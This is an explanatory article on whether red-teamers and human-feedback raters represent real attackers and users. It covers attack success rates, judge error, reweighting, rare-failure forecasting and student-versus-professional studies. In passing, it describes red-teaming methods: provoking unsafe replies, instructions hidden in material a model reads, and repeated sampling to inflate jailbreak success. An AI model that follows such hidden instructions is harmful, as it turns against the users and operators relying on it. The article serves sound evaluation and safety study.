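# Do Red-Teamers and Feedback Raters Represent Real Attackers and Users?

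## Who tests and rates AI models, and whom they stand in for

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing. Before releasing a model, a company usually brings in two groups of people. Red-teamers try to make the model misbehave so that the company can find and fix its flaws. Raters, also called annotators or labellers, judge or compare the model's answers, and the company trains the model towards the answers they favour. The best-known training method that uses these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

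Red-teamers and feedback raters are both stand-ins for other people. A red-teamer plays someone who will attack the model after release, such as a fraudster, a spy or a bored teenager, and a rater judges the model's responses on behalf of the people who will use it. The target population is the group the developer wants to draw a conclusion about, here real attackers or real users. Whether a finding about stand-ins also holds for the target population is a question of external validity, the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, tasks, settings or times.

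### What a red-teamer does

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, traces the term "red-teaming" to Cold War military simulations in which the enemy team was red. Computer-security specialists borrowed it for the work of professionals who break into a building or network the way a real intruder would. AI developers use it more loosely. Much of their red-teaming consists of typing prompts into a chat window, which some experts consider closer to stress-testing software than to emulating an attack.

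Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, reprinted the instructions for what they called adversarial conversations with Google's dialogue model of the same name. The worker starts a chat in English on any topic and tries on every turn to provoke an unsafe reply. A list defines unsafe replies, which include encouragement of self-harm, slurs and conspiracy theories. When one appears, the worker clicks a thumbs-down button and can pick a reason from a menu, such as misinformation or unfair bias. The chat lasts five to ten exchanges, and a worker who has provoked nothing unsafe by the tenth starts a new one. In a separate task, three other workers judge each of the model's replies.

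A threat model should make the differences between testers and real attackers explicit by stating who the attackers are, what they want and what resources they have. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, along with 104 research papers, and found little agreement on threat models. The companies more often set a broad goal, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, than a specific one. Some researchers assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can tamper with the training data or has enough computing power to search automatically for text that breaks the model's defences. The paper proposed questions for anyone planning such an exercise, including whether the participants' resources realistically mirror the adversary's.

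Developers often summarise the outcome of red-teaming as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks judged to have produced the forbidden behaviour. This rate depends both on the people who choose which attacks to try and on the people or programs that judge which attempts succeeded. The judging matters because much of the research concerns harms that people dispute. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what the harm is and how serious it is. Only 19 dealt solely with harms whose definition people agree on, such as the leaking of private data. A red-teaming result can therefore depend on two sets of stand-ins, one for the attackers and one for the public affected by the output.

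### What a rater does

The clearest account of a rating task is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and includes pictures of the rating screen. The left side shows an instruction given to the model, such as to summarise a news article about research on parrots, and the right side shows one of the model's answers. The worker scores the answer from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, contains violent content or gives harmful advice. After rating all the answers, the worker drags them into order from best to worst, with ties allowed. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, OpenAI advised workers to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

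Each ranking breaks down into pairs. A worker who ranks *K* answers supplies *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so the InstructGPT raters, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, supplied between 6 and 36 from a single prompt (less any ties, which OpenAI dropped). Records of this sort are preference data. The developer then fits a second model to them, the reward model, which assigns every answer *x* a score *r*(*x*). Early projects generally used the Bradley–Terry model for this, as Chalkidis found in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have published about six families of models. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

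P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If 70% of raters prefer A, the fitted gap between the two scores is about 0.85. In the last step, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it from changing too much.

The reward model in this set-up gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking. Training therefore pushes the language model towards A for everybody, including people who resemble the 30% of raters who preferred B. If the majority view among raters is a minority view among users, training favours the answer that most users like less. Raters often disagree. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Because of cost, most comparisons went to a single rater, so OpenAI could not see where a second rater would have chosen differently.

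### Where the workers come from

Nobody draws red-teamers at random from the world's attackers, or raters from the world's users. Most pools are convenience samples, made up of participants chosen because they are easy to reach. Five sources supply nearly all of them:

- crowdworkers, who pick up small paid tasks on online platforms
- contractors, whom a developer hires for longer stretches through firms such as Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI
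- specialists in fields such as medicine, law or national security
- people who enter a contest, like the thousands who signed up to attack eight models at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023
- the company's own staff

Increasingly there is also a sixth source, which is not human: language models that attack other language models, or grade them.

Different kinds of red-teamers also work with different amounts of time and resources. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, and contest entrants were limited to a single task. Specialists had few limits on time or computing power, and two developers reported six to seven months of testing before release. Crowd teams had little time and looked for quick successes, so they may not have tested risks that take longer to exploit. Specialists prioritized different risks and explored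 them in more detail, but the choice of specialists determines what they look for. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, likewise concludes that a red team's composition and instructions can significantly influence what it finds.

Two projects from 2022 published unusually full figures on their workers. They are history now, but few later projects have given as much detail.

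| | LaMDA: conversations | LaMDA: safety labels | InstructGPT: ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of pool | 106 volunteers, 20 crowdworkers | 116 | about 40 (19 answered the survey) |
| Location | US | US | mostly US and Southeast Asia |
| Female | 37% | 46% | 44% |
| Under 35 | 62% | 45% | 74% |
| 55 or older | 4% | 15% | 5% |
| College degree or higher | 91% | 77% | 89% |

These groups were young and highly educated. Thoppilan and colleagues sought a representative set of voices but warned that their workers might not fully reflect the user base. The InstructGPT percentages come from so few people that one person changes them by five percentage points. The 22% who were Filipino and the 22% who were Bangladeshi were about four people each.

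Raters can also be selected for their judgments, which demographic data don't show. OpenAI screened candidates for InstructGPT partly on how often they agreed with its own researchers, both in flagging sensitive text and in ranking answers, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. This is sensible quality control, but it also removes people who understood the task and disagreed with the researchers. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees, and about 96% of the prompts were in English. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the result as alignment to a particular set of labellers, to the researchers who instructed them and to the customers who wrote the prompts, and does not claim that these are the right people.

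The number of contributors can also be misleading, because some supply far more data than others. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, 56 contractors supplied demonstrations and comparisons, but the five most productive supplied about half of the data. Even a balanced pool of contractors can therefore produce a model shaped largely by a few of them.

### What developers disclose now

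Developers now publish fewer such details. Chalkidis used ten questions to assess the documentation of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama earned high marks. The survey found no information on the hiring or background of raters in recent projects. Commercial secrecy is one likely reason. Another is that developers now generate much of their training data with models, so there may be less human rating to describe. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and machine feedback behind the latest models. Professional workforces produce the human feedback for the most popular ones.

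Companies publish safety documents called system cards alongside new models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the section on crowd workers is one paragraph long. Anthropic lists three jobs (choosing between answers, evaluating safety and adversarial testing) and sets out its standards for pay and working conditions, but omits how many workers there are, where they live and what they know. Elsewhere, Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations in-house. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, does not mention raters in its section on data and training. To test resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, OpenAI relied heavily on attacks written by other models.

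Red-teaming has at times been better documented than rating. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI reported using more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from an early exercise with 324 crowdworkers. But Feffer and colleagues found no common standard for such reports, and the public could see examples of what the testers had found in only three of the six cases they studied. Outsiders generally lack the information to begin judging how closely a pool of testers or raters resembles real attackers or users.

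### Two very different target populations

Real attackers are self-selected and few compared with users. Paying testers by the hour does not reproduce their motives. Attackers also try to stay hidden, and there is no list of them to sample from. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations, but the evidence comes largely from the AI companies' own security analyses. Harm from scams, blackmail and similar crimes is well documented, but systematic data on how often it happens remain limited.

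Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week in early 2026, and the total number of users has since passed a billion. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Developers can observe users directly through their conversations and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although the users who give ratings are again self-selected.

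Attackers and users also need to be summarized differently. The whole distribution of users matters, but among attackers the most capable or most persistent few matter most, because one person who gets through can do the damage and tell others how.

If one potential attacker in 10,000 has the skill to defeat a model's safeguards, a random sample of 100 potential attackers has about a 1% chance of including such a person, so the safeguards will almost certainly hold during the test. By contrast, a random sample of 100 users is enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share of users who prefer one answer to another, whether there are a million users or a billion.

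Persistent attackers, like skilled ones, are more likely to succeed. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a model passes only if it withstands every one of a set number of attempts. A separate set of 1,810 attacks from the testing company Gray Swan hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads while working. On these attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, against 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% in 15 would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 45% chance of getting through. The 45% is only an illustration because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failure, and some targets may withstand any number of attempts. Even so, an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how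 many attempts were allowed, and real attackers choose how many to make.

Red-teaming therefore gives stronger evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. A crowdworker who breaks a model in half an hour has shown that the flaw exists, even if that worker is nothing like a criminal. When the crowdworker fails, a better attacker may still succeed, which is why Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low. A successful attack also does not show how often the flaw will cause trouble. OpenAI cautions that the error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests are not representative of average traffic, and offers the scores mainly for comparing models.

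The division between attackers and users is not sharp. A company deciding how many staff it needs to investigate misuse has to know about ordinary attackers as well as brilliant ones. An average over users can also hide failures that affect a minority. An answer that serves 99% of a billion people well still fails ten million, and even a randomly chosen pool of 40 raters has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them.

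## When a result from one group holds for another

Suppose testers get past a model's safeguards in 12 of 100 attempts. That 12% describes those testers and those attempts, but the developer usually wants to know something else, such as how often real fraudsters would succeed. In statistics, the number a study produces is called an estimate, and the quantity the researcher wants to know about the target population is called the estimand. Running 10,000 attempts instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still measure how often the testers succeed, which may be far from how often fraudsters do.

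### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares red-teaming to a hypothetical drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Saying that the new drug would also help patients outside the trial is an inference about a wider population. Calling it "superior" requires a further judgment that three-year survival is the right yardstick despite side effects and cost. Claiming that one model is safer than another because its attack success rate is lower requires the same kinds of inference and judgment, but red-teamers often leave the wider population undefined.

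To define it, Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- success criteria, which settle whether a response to a harmful request counts as undesirable behaviour
- a distribution over goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each one
- conditions, such as the attackers' resources, their information and the constraints they work under

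The estimand is then the probability that an attack succeeds by those criteria, under those conditions, when the goal comes from that distribution. In a real test, a list of prompts stands in for the attackers' goals, a human or automated judge applies the success criteria, and the testers bring their own skills and time. Each of these substitutions can make the estimate differ from the estimand.

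A list of "harmful" prompts can include requests that are not harmful. One well-known comparison of jailbreaks used 160 such prompts, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that answering it would not violate the companies' rules under any reasonable reading. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such a list is poor evidence that a model helps people do harm.

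The judge can be wrong too. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures the judge wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

One of two equally vulnerable models can look safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. For example, attacks might succeed half the time on both models, and the judge might be right about 80% of the responses from each. If the judge catches 90% of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%.

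The number of tries allowed also changes what a success rate measures, so part of a jailbreak's apparent strength can come from repetition alone. One research team reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival method. Its own jailbreak effectively succeeded if any of 392 sampled responses was harmful, while the rival method got one response per prompt. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful prompts to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the prompts produced at least one response judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

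### Reweighting one group to resemble another

Once the estimand is clear, the simplest way to carry a result across is to break the stand-ins into groups and change how much each group counts. If group *g* makes up a share *w*<sub>g</sub> of the target population, and the average result in that group is *m*<sub>g</sub>, then

target average = Σ *w*<sub>g</sub> × *m*<sub>g</sub>.

Consider raters choosing between answers A and B, with these made-up figures:

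| | Prefer answer A | Share of raters | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| Older people | 40% | 20% | 70% |

Among the raters, A wins with 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. Among the users, A narrowly loses with 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%. Every rater answered honestly, and raters have the same preferences as users of the same age, so the winner changes only because the two populations have different mixes of ages.

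This correction is called post-stratification. A researcher reweights the groups in a sample to match their shares in the target population. HUMAINE, a project that ranks chatbots by the votes of people from different demographic groups, uses it. In the example, each older rater counts 3.5 times (70% divided by 20%) and each younger rater 0.375 times. The result therefore depends heavily on a few people. With 100 raters, only 20 of them older, the reweighted figure is about as precise as one from a random sample of 40 users, with a margin of error of around 15 percentage points. The reweighted figure is precise enough to cast doubt on the 64%, but far too imprecise to show that B wins. Distinguishing 49% from 50% would take a random sample of nearly 10,000 users.

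Post-stratification works under two conditions. One is overlap, which means that every kind of person in the target population must also appear in the sample. If a pool has no older raters, it has no *m*<sub>g</sub> for older people, and weighting can't provide one.

The other condition is that, within each group, participants do not differ from non-participants in any unmeasured way that affects the answer. Older people who sign up for online rating work may be unusually comfortable with technology. Suppose 60% of them prefer A, compared with 40% of older users in general. The reweighted estimate would then be 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 60% = 63%. The developer would still pick the wrong answer, and would be more confident in it after correcting for age.

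Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, give the general form of this condition for treatment effects, the differences that an intervention makes to an outcome. A result from one group can fail to hold for another if some variable affects both who joins the study and how strongly they respond to the treatment. If everyone responds alike, the sample doesn't need to be representative. That is why some survey experiments on convenience samples have matched those on national samples, even though the participants differed a great deal. The condition is hard to check because a researcher has to know which variables matter. Egami and Hartman reanalysed an experiment in Miami in which canvassers tried to reduce prejudice against transgender people. To extend the result to all adults in Florida, they adjusted for age, sex, race, ideology, religiosity and party. They warn that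 the adjustment would still fail if an unmeasured variable, such as interest in politics, affected both who took part and how far people changed their minds.

Crowdworkers who rate AI output may also skip the most upsetting material, so the remaining ratings come disproportionately from people who can tolerate it. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to this problem. Its method gives more weight to a completed rating if that kind of rater or content is common in the target population or often missing from the ratings. It also trains a model to predict missing ratings, partly from the guesses of a language model told to answer as a person of a given background. The final estimate can be valid if either the weights or the predictions are good enough. Both, however, depend on the assumption that raters and users with the same recorded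 characteristics would, on average, rate the same content alike. If the survey didn't ask about the characteristic that makes their ratings differ, neither the weights nor the predictions will correct for it.

### Why a bigger pool may not help

AI companies have far more feedback from users than any survey could collect, which makes it tempting to let quantity make up for selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows how little it can do. For any sample of *n* people from a population of *N*, the gap between the sample average and the population average is exactly

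error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

Here *f* = *n*/*N* is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how much people differ. ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. A random draw keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people select themselves.

Meng estimated ρ for a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. It was about −0.005, which most researchers would consider negligible. If 2.3 million people answer, or 1% of eligible voters, the square root is about 9.95 and σ is about 0.5, so the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people would typically be off by about as much. Somebody who treated the 2.3 million answers as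 a random sample would report a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point, far smaller than the actual error. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way this false confidence grows with the amount of data.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbot ratings. If 10 million of a billion users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the correlation between liking an answer and clicking is again 0.005, the ratings are about as accurate as those from 400 randomly chosen users. With only 2.3 million clicks, the equivalent is about 90 users. At a given correlation, accuracy depends on the share of the population in the sample, and even an enormous sample is a small share of a billion users. The size of the population hardly matters if the sample is random, which Meng compares to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for any size of pot if the cook has stirred it.

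Developers cannot routinely use the formula to correct their results, because calculating ρ requires the answers of the people who did not respond. Meng could estimate ρ because an election revealed how everybody had voted. Developers rarely get such a check on what their users prefer.

### When no tester resembles the attacker

Red-teaming often violates overlap. Suppose the testers never succeed, 99% of attackers have similar skills, and the other 1% have a skill that no tester has. The success rate in that 1% could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the average over all attackers lies between 0 and 1%. Even this narrow range means that, out of 10,000 attackers, anywhere from none to 100 could get through, and the test gives no basis for choosing a number in between. Giving more weight to the best testers does not help, because they lack the skill too.

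Reweighting can therefore work only if the relevant characteristic varies within the study. Egami and Hartman give the example of a campaign to raise turnout. An experiment across Florida that covers both safe and competitive districts can be reweighted for a state with a different mix. An experiment in one safe district contains no information about competitive ones, so a researcher would need a theory of how competition alters the effect to apply the result there. In red-teaming, a pool with a few experienced criminals or professional hackers is like the statewide experiment, and a pool of crowdworkers is like the single district.

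More testing by the same sorts of people does not supply the missing comparison. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) study trials of small loans in several countries. Six trials allow at most five independent comparisons between countries, too few to separate the effects of nine features of the lending conditions. Enrolling more borrowers makes each result more precise but doesn't add comparisons. For a new country, Boyarsky and colleagues calculate the range of effects that fits both the trials and a stated assumption, rather than a single prediction.

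The same reasoning applies to red teams. Suppose crowdworkers with an hour each break a model 10% of the time, and specialists with a week each break it 70% of the time. Skill and time together add 60 percentage points, but nobody has tested one without the other, so we don't know how often specialists with an hour each would succeed. If the two effects add together and neither lowers the success rate, the answer is anywhere from 10% to 70%. If the developer also assumes that neither adds more than 40 points, skill must add between 20 and 40, and the range shrinks to 30–50%. The narrower range comes entirely from that assumption. Testing a third team of specialists with an hour each would show the actual rate without it.

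A study can also differ from its target in ways other than who takes part. Egami and Hartman distinguish four dimensions of external validity: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. A test with perfectly representative attackers could still mislead if it used an early version of the model (treatment), scored written instructions when the concern is whether somebody can carry them out (outcome), or carried no risk of arrest (context). Reweighting the participants would not correct any of these differences. Egami and Hartman recommend designing the study to resemble the target as closely as possible, especially for treatments and outcomes, because later corrections require assumptions that are hard to defend. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state the population, task, organisational setting and AI system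 to which each trial's findings apply.

### Failures too rare for the test

Even testers who perfectly resemble real attackers can miss a failure because there are fewer of them. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 independent tests is 1 − 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 9.5%, but a million uses at the same rate would produce about 100 failures. The developer would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure before release.

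Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a run of tests without a failure should change someone's beliefs about a model's failure rate. If someone thinks rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 are equally likely, 1,000 tests without a failure should, by Kaur's formula, lower their confidence in the higher rate from 50% to only about 49%. Far fewer tests are needed when failures are common. With possible rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 tests without a failure shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. But when the higher rate is below roughly 1 in 70,000 and the lower rate is half of it, even 100,000 tests without a failure cannot shift the odds by a factor of two.

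Better testers can avoid part of this problem. Kaur points out that a failure rate depends on both the model and the testing procedure, so a more skilful procedure changes what can be inferred from the result. If a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A team that breaks 90% of both kinds has a high attack success rate, but its results provide no evidence about whether a model is safe.

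In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from small tests by getting more information from each prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that draws a refusal on the first try may draw a harmful answer on the hundredth. For every prompt in the test, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

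As a simplified example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size. Under the pattern that Jones and colleagues rely on, it falls to two-thirds of its size again with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 would have an exponent of about 2.7, or a probability of 0.2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 would have an exponent of about 1.8, or a probability of 1.7%. The developer can therefore predict a noticeable danger without having seen a harmful answer. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Its justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height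 of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time and underestimated the danger 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time. The forecasts are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a company deciding whether to release a model.

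The forecasts also depend on the test prompts and the later prompts coming from the same distribution. In the misuse experiments they did, because another language model wrote all of them from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may change their prompts in response to what the model does. The method extrapolates from a few attempts to many attempts of the same kind, so it cannot use crowdworkers' attempts to predict the results of spies' attempts. A developer could make the test prompts more like real attacks by sampling from records of past misuse, but those records omit future attackers and those nobody has caught.

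### Which claims carry over most easily

Some conclusions depend much less than others on how closely red-teamers and raters resemble real attackers and users. The conclusions below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to carry over from one group to another.

1. A flaw exists. One success that others can reproduce is enough, whoever found it. Chouldechova and colleagues call red-teaming of this kind an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism. In Kaur's calculation, if the procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 100. The finding still depends on the success criteria, and on users having access to the same version of the model.

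2. One option beats another. The stand-ins may succeed more or less often than real attackers, provided that the better safeguard is better for both. Egami and Hartman call this generalising the sign of an effect, and suggest testing it on deliberately varied groups. If a safeguard lowers the success of novices, contest entrants and professional hackers alike, and its effect on real attackers lies somewhere within the range of those three effects, it lowers theirs too. An attacker whose response lies outside that range breaks the argument. So do groups with opposite preferences, like the younger and older raters above.

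3. An effect has a given size. Suppose a safeguard cuts the success rate of testers from 40% to 20%, and real attackers succeed 60% of the time without it. If the safeguard removes 20 percentage points from everyone, their rate falls to 40%. If it halves everyone's success, the rate falls to 30%. The test fits both predictions. To carry over the size, a developer needs to know which pattern holds and whether any other difference between testers and attackers changes the effect.

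4. A failure has a given frequency. Anything that raises or lowers the success rate now matters, including the attackers' goals, skill and persistence. In a comparison of two safeguards, some of these influences cancel out because they affect both sides equally. In a frequency, none do. A forecast of the number of incidents also requires the number of attempts, which a red team cannot observe.

5. No flaw exists. This is a claim about every attacker and every prompt, including ones that nobody has thought of. Failed attacks by capable and varied teams can make a serious flaw less likely, but they never rule one out.

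The order is a rule of thumb. A large difference in frequency may hold in a new population even when a close comparison reverses, and a badly chosen success criterion can undermine even the claim that a flaw exists. Still, the order explains why the same group of students or crowdworkers can be adequate for finding bugs but almost useless for predicting how often criminals will exploit them.

### What raters are for

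The target population for attackers is clear in principle, but for raters the developer first has to decide whose judgment matters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that raters can play three different roles, and that developers often mix them up without noticing. Each role requires a different kind of representativeness.

Raters may serve as an extension of the designers' judgment. The designers cannot read a million answers, so they hire people to choose as they would. The right raters are those who best reproduce the designers' decisions, and they need not resemble the public. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI selected workers partly for agreement with its researchers. On this view, the designers may overrule a rater whenever they disagree.

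When raters instead provide evidence, the choice of raters depends on what the evidence is about. To judge whether a dose of medicine is safe, the developer needs people with medical knowledge, whose ages and politics are mostly irrelevant. To learn whether a community finds a phrase offensive, the developer needs a sample that reflects the community, and disagreement among raters is part of the finding. Coyne argues that diversity matters more than proportional representation when the developer wants to identify ways an answer might hurt people. A small minority may notice a harm that everybody else overlooks.

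In the remaining role, raters have the authority to settle a question because of who they are, much as a jury or a legislature does, even if the designers think they are mistaken. Coyne suggests this role for questions such as whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. A single worker on an online platform lacks this authority, but a group could acquire it if its members were a random or representative selection of the public and the company agreed to be bound by their decisions. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

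A company that confuses these roles can lose the information it set out to collect. For example, it may want to learn what the public finds offensive but dismiss raters who disagree with its staff. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. When workers must judge whether an answer is "harmless", some may apply company policy, others their own conscience or their guess about what most people think, and the reward model then learns from a mixture of all three. Coyne also warns that a company can present its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control of the outcome, and so appear to share responsibility that it still holds.

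Coyne mainly recommends splitting rating into separate tasks and choosing the raters' role in each. Designers could decide on a model's tone, experts could check its facts, and a representative group could settle political questions. Coyne leaves open how much each task should count when their results conflict.

The answer in the age example depends on the raters' role. If raters extend the designers' judgment, the only question is whether the designers would have picked A, so neither the 64% nor the 49% matters. If raters are evidence of what users like, the 49% is the figure to estimate, and post-stratification is a legitimate way to estimate it from a lopsided pool. If raters hold authority, reweighting is much harder to defend, because it would give each of 20 older raters three and a half votes on behalf of millions of older people who had no chance of being chosen.

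## Students and professionals compared on programming and security tasks

Nobody can recruit a sample of real attackers to check how well red-teamers predict their behaviour. Researchers can run a similar check in software engineering, where most experiments use students in place of professional programmers. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015) cites a count in which 87% of the experiments published between 1993 and 2002 did so. Professionals are expensive but can be recruited, and dozens of studies have compared people with different levels of experience on the same task.

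### Similar answers from small groups

Martin Höst and colleagues (2000) asked 25 final-year master's students and 17 professionals, who averaged 11 years of experience, to assess how much each of ten factors affects how long a software project takes. The factors included staff competence and product complexity. The two groups gave much the same assessments, which Feitelson finds especially interesting because the task called for judgment rather than technical skill.

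Iflaah Salman and colleagues (2015) compared the quality of code written by 17 graduate students and 24 professionals. When both groups tried test-driven development (writing each test before the code that has to pass it) for the first time, their code was about equally good. Its quality differed between the groups when they used the traditional methods they already knew. Professionals seem to lose much of the advantage of practice when a method is new to them. If the same holds for attacks on AI models, the gap between amateurs and professionals should be narrow when a type of attack is new and widen as the professionals get used to it.

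Similar results from samples this small are weak evidence that students and professionals perform the same. With 25 people in one group and 17 in the other, an experiment has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual significance threshold. These studies would usually have missed a difference of that size, even though it would matter a good deal in practice.

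### Scores differ, rankings often agree

Feitelson's review covers several dozen comparisons. In many of them, students ranked the alternatives in the same order as professionals, although the professionals were usually faster or more effective. For example, Adam Porter and Lawrence Votta had 48 graduate students and 18 professionals test methods of finding faults in requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. The two groups' scores differed, but the methods compared the same way in both.

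Another experiment in the review tested three techniques for finding defects in code with 36 students and 26 professionals. The professionals found about twice as many defects. Otherwise, the results for the three techniques were so similar in the two groups that Feitelson calls the student experiment an excellent approximation of the professional one. However, neither group showed a significant difference between the techniques, so the experiment did not test whether students' results can identify the technique that works best for professionals.

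Students can also resemble professionals overall but differ from them on what matters most. In code reviews, 77% of the issues that students raised and 71% of those that professionals raised concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Faults in what the program does made up 13% of the students' issues and 21% of the professionals', so using the student figure to predict the professional one would give an estimate more than a third too low.

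The ranking of methods or designs sometimes depends on who is tested. Victor Basili and Richard Selby (1987) compared three ways of finding faults, using 42 students and 32 professionals. Reading the code worked best for the professionals, but in one of the student experiments the three methods were indistinguishable. A later experiment with 158 participants compared two designs for coffee-machine software. Undergraduates and junior consultants struggled to maintain the design that textbooks recommend, while graduate students and senior consultants did better with it than with the alternative. A company that tested only one of these two groups would have picked the wrong design for the other.

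In these cases, even the claim that one option beats another did not carry over. Feitelson advises matching participants to the task. Students near the end of a degree are adequate for comparing straightforward tools that take little time to learn, but they are a poor choice for studying professional practices or skills that take years to acquire. By that standard, students might stand in for someone who spends an hour typing prompts into a chatbot, but not for a hacker who spends months working through a company's network.

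The setting can matter as much as the people. In one classroom exercise, students playing clients spread a product's requirements evenly across the priority levels, whereas real clients tend to mark nearly everything as most important. Other students, who were working on a large project with industrial partners, did the same as real clients because they faced the same problem as professionals.

### Students who fixed more bugs than professionals

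*Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) compared 62 undergraduates with 42 professionals from two multinational companies in Italy. Everyone tried to fix bugs that the researchers had inserted into the same Java version of Pac-Man, and nobody could use AI. On average, the students fixed 55% of the bugs they were given and the professionals fixed 28%.

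The percentages exaggerate the gap. The students had 40 minutes to fix four bugs, while the professionals had 45 minutes to fix the same four and two more. The percentages work out to an average of about 2.2 bugs fixed by the students and 1.7 by the professionals, and the median participant in both groups fixed two. Romano and colleagues also calculated bugs fixed per hour, a fairer measure. The students still did better, at 3.3 to 2.3, and the difference was statistically significant.

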